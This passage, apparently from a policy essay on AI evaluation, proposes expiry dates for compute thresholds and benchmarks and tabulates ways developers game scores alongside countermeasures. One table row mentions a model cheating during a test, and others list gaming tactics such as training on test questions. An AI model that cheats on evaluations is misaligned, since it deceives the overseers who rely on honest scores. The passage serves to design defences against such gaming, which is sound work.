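Even an honest score can go out of date, so thresholds should have an expiry date. For a compute threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability, officials can estimate a sensible date from the rate at which training becomes more efficient. If they can tolerate being wrong by a factor of three, the threshold lasts for

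ln(3) / ln(efficiency gain per year)

That is about two years and four months at a gain of 1.6 times a year, one year at 3 times, and less than six months at 10 times. Since estimates of the gain differ so much, a yearly review seems a reasonable compromise.

If the duties lapsed when the review deadline passed, companies would gain by delaying the review. If the threshold instead fell automatically to a third of its old value, companies that considered this too strict would have a reason to bring officials evidence. However, every review gives companies another chance to lobby.

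Benchmark organisers could also set an expiry rule, announcing in advance that they will stop ranking models once the leaders' scores are too close for the test to distinguish reliably. This would make it harder for companies to keep advertising scores on a benchmark that is no longer informative, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

The table matches these designs to the kinds of gaming they address.

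| What a developer might do | Design that makes it harder | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the test questions | Private questions, replaced regularly | Training on close imitations; scores from different versions are hard to compare |
| Submit many times and learn from the scores | The Ladder | Several accounts or private variants |
| Tune the harness for one test | A common harness, with the developer's own result beside it | The common harness may suit some models better than others |
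| Choose a lenient auditor | Random assignment, central payment and repeat tests | Auditors may all miss the same ability |
| Neglect whatever nobody measures | A second indicator for the neglected quality, or weaker rewards for the first | Some qualities have no good measure |
| Inflate a score because a lot depends on it | Less weight on the score, or duties that rise in steps | Investors can't commit to the lower weight |
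| Let the model cheat during a test | Random checks of complete test records | Rare cheating is expensive to find |
| Advertise a score from a faulty benchmark | A published audit trail with a separate score for the sound tasks | Few people may read it |
| Reach the same capability with less counted compute | Expiry dates for thresholds | Each renewal invites lobbying |
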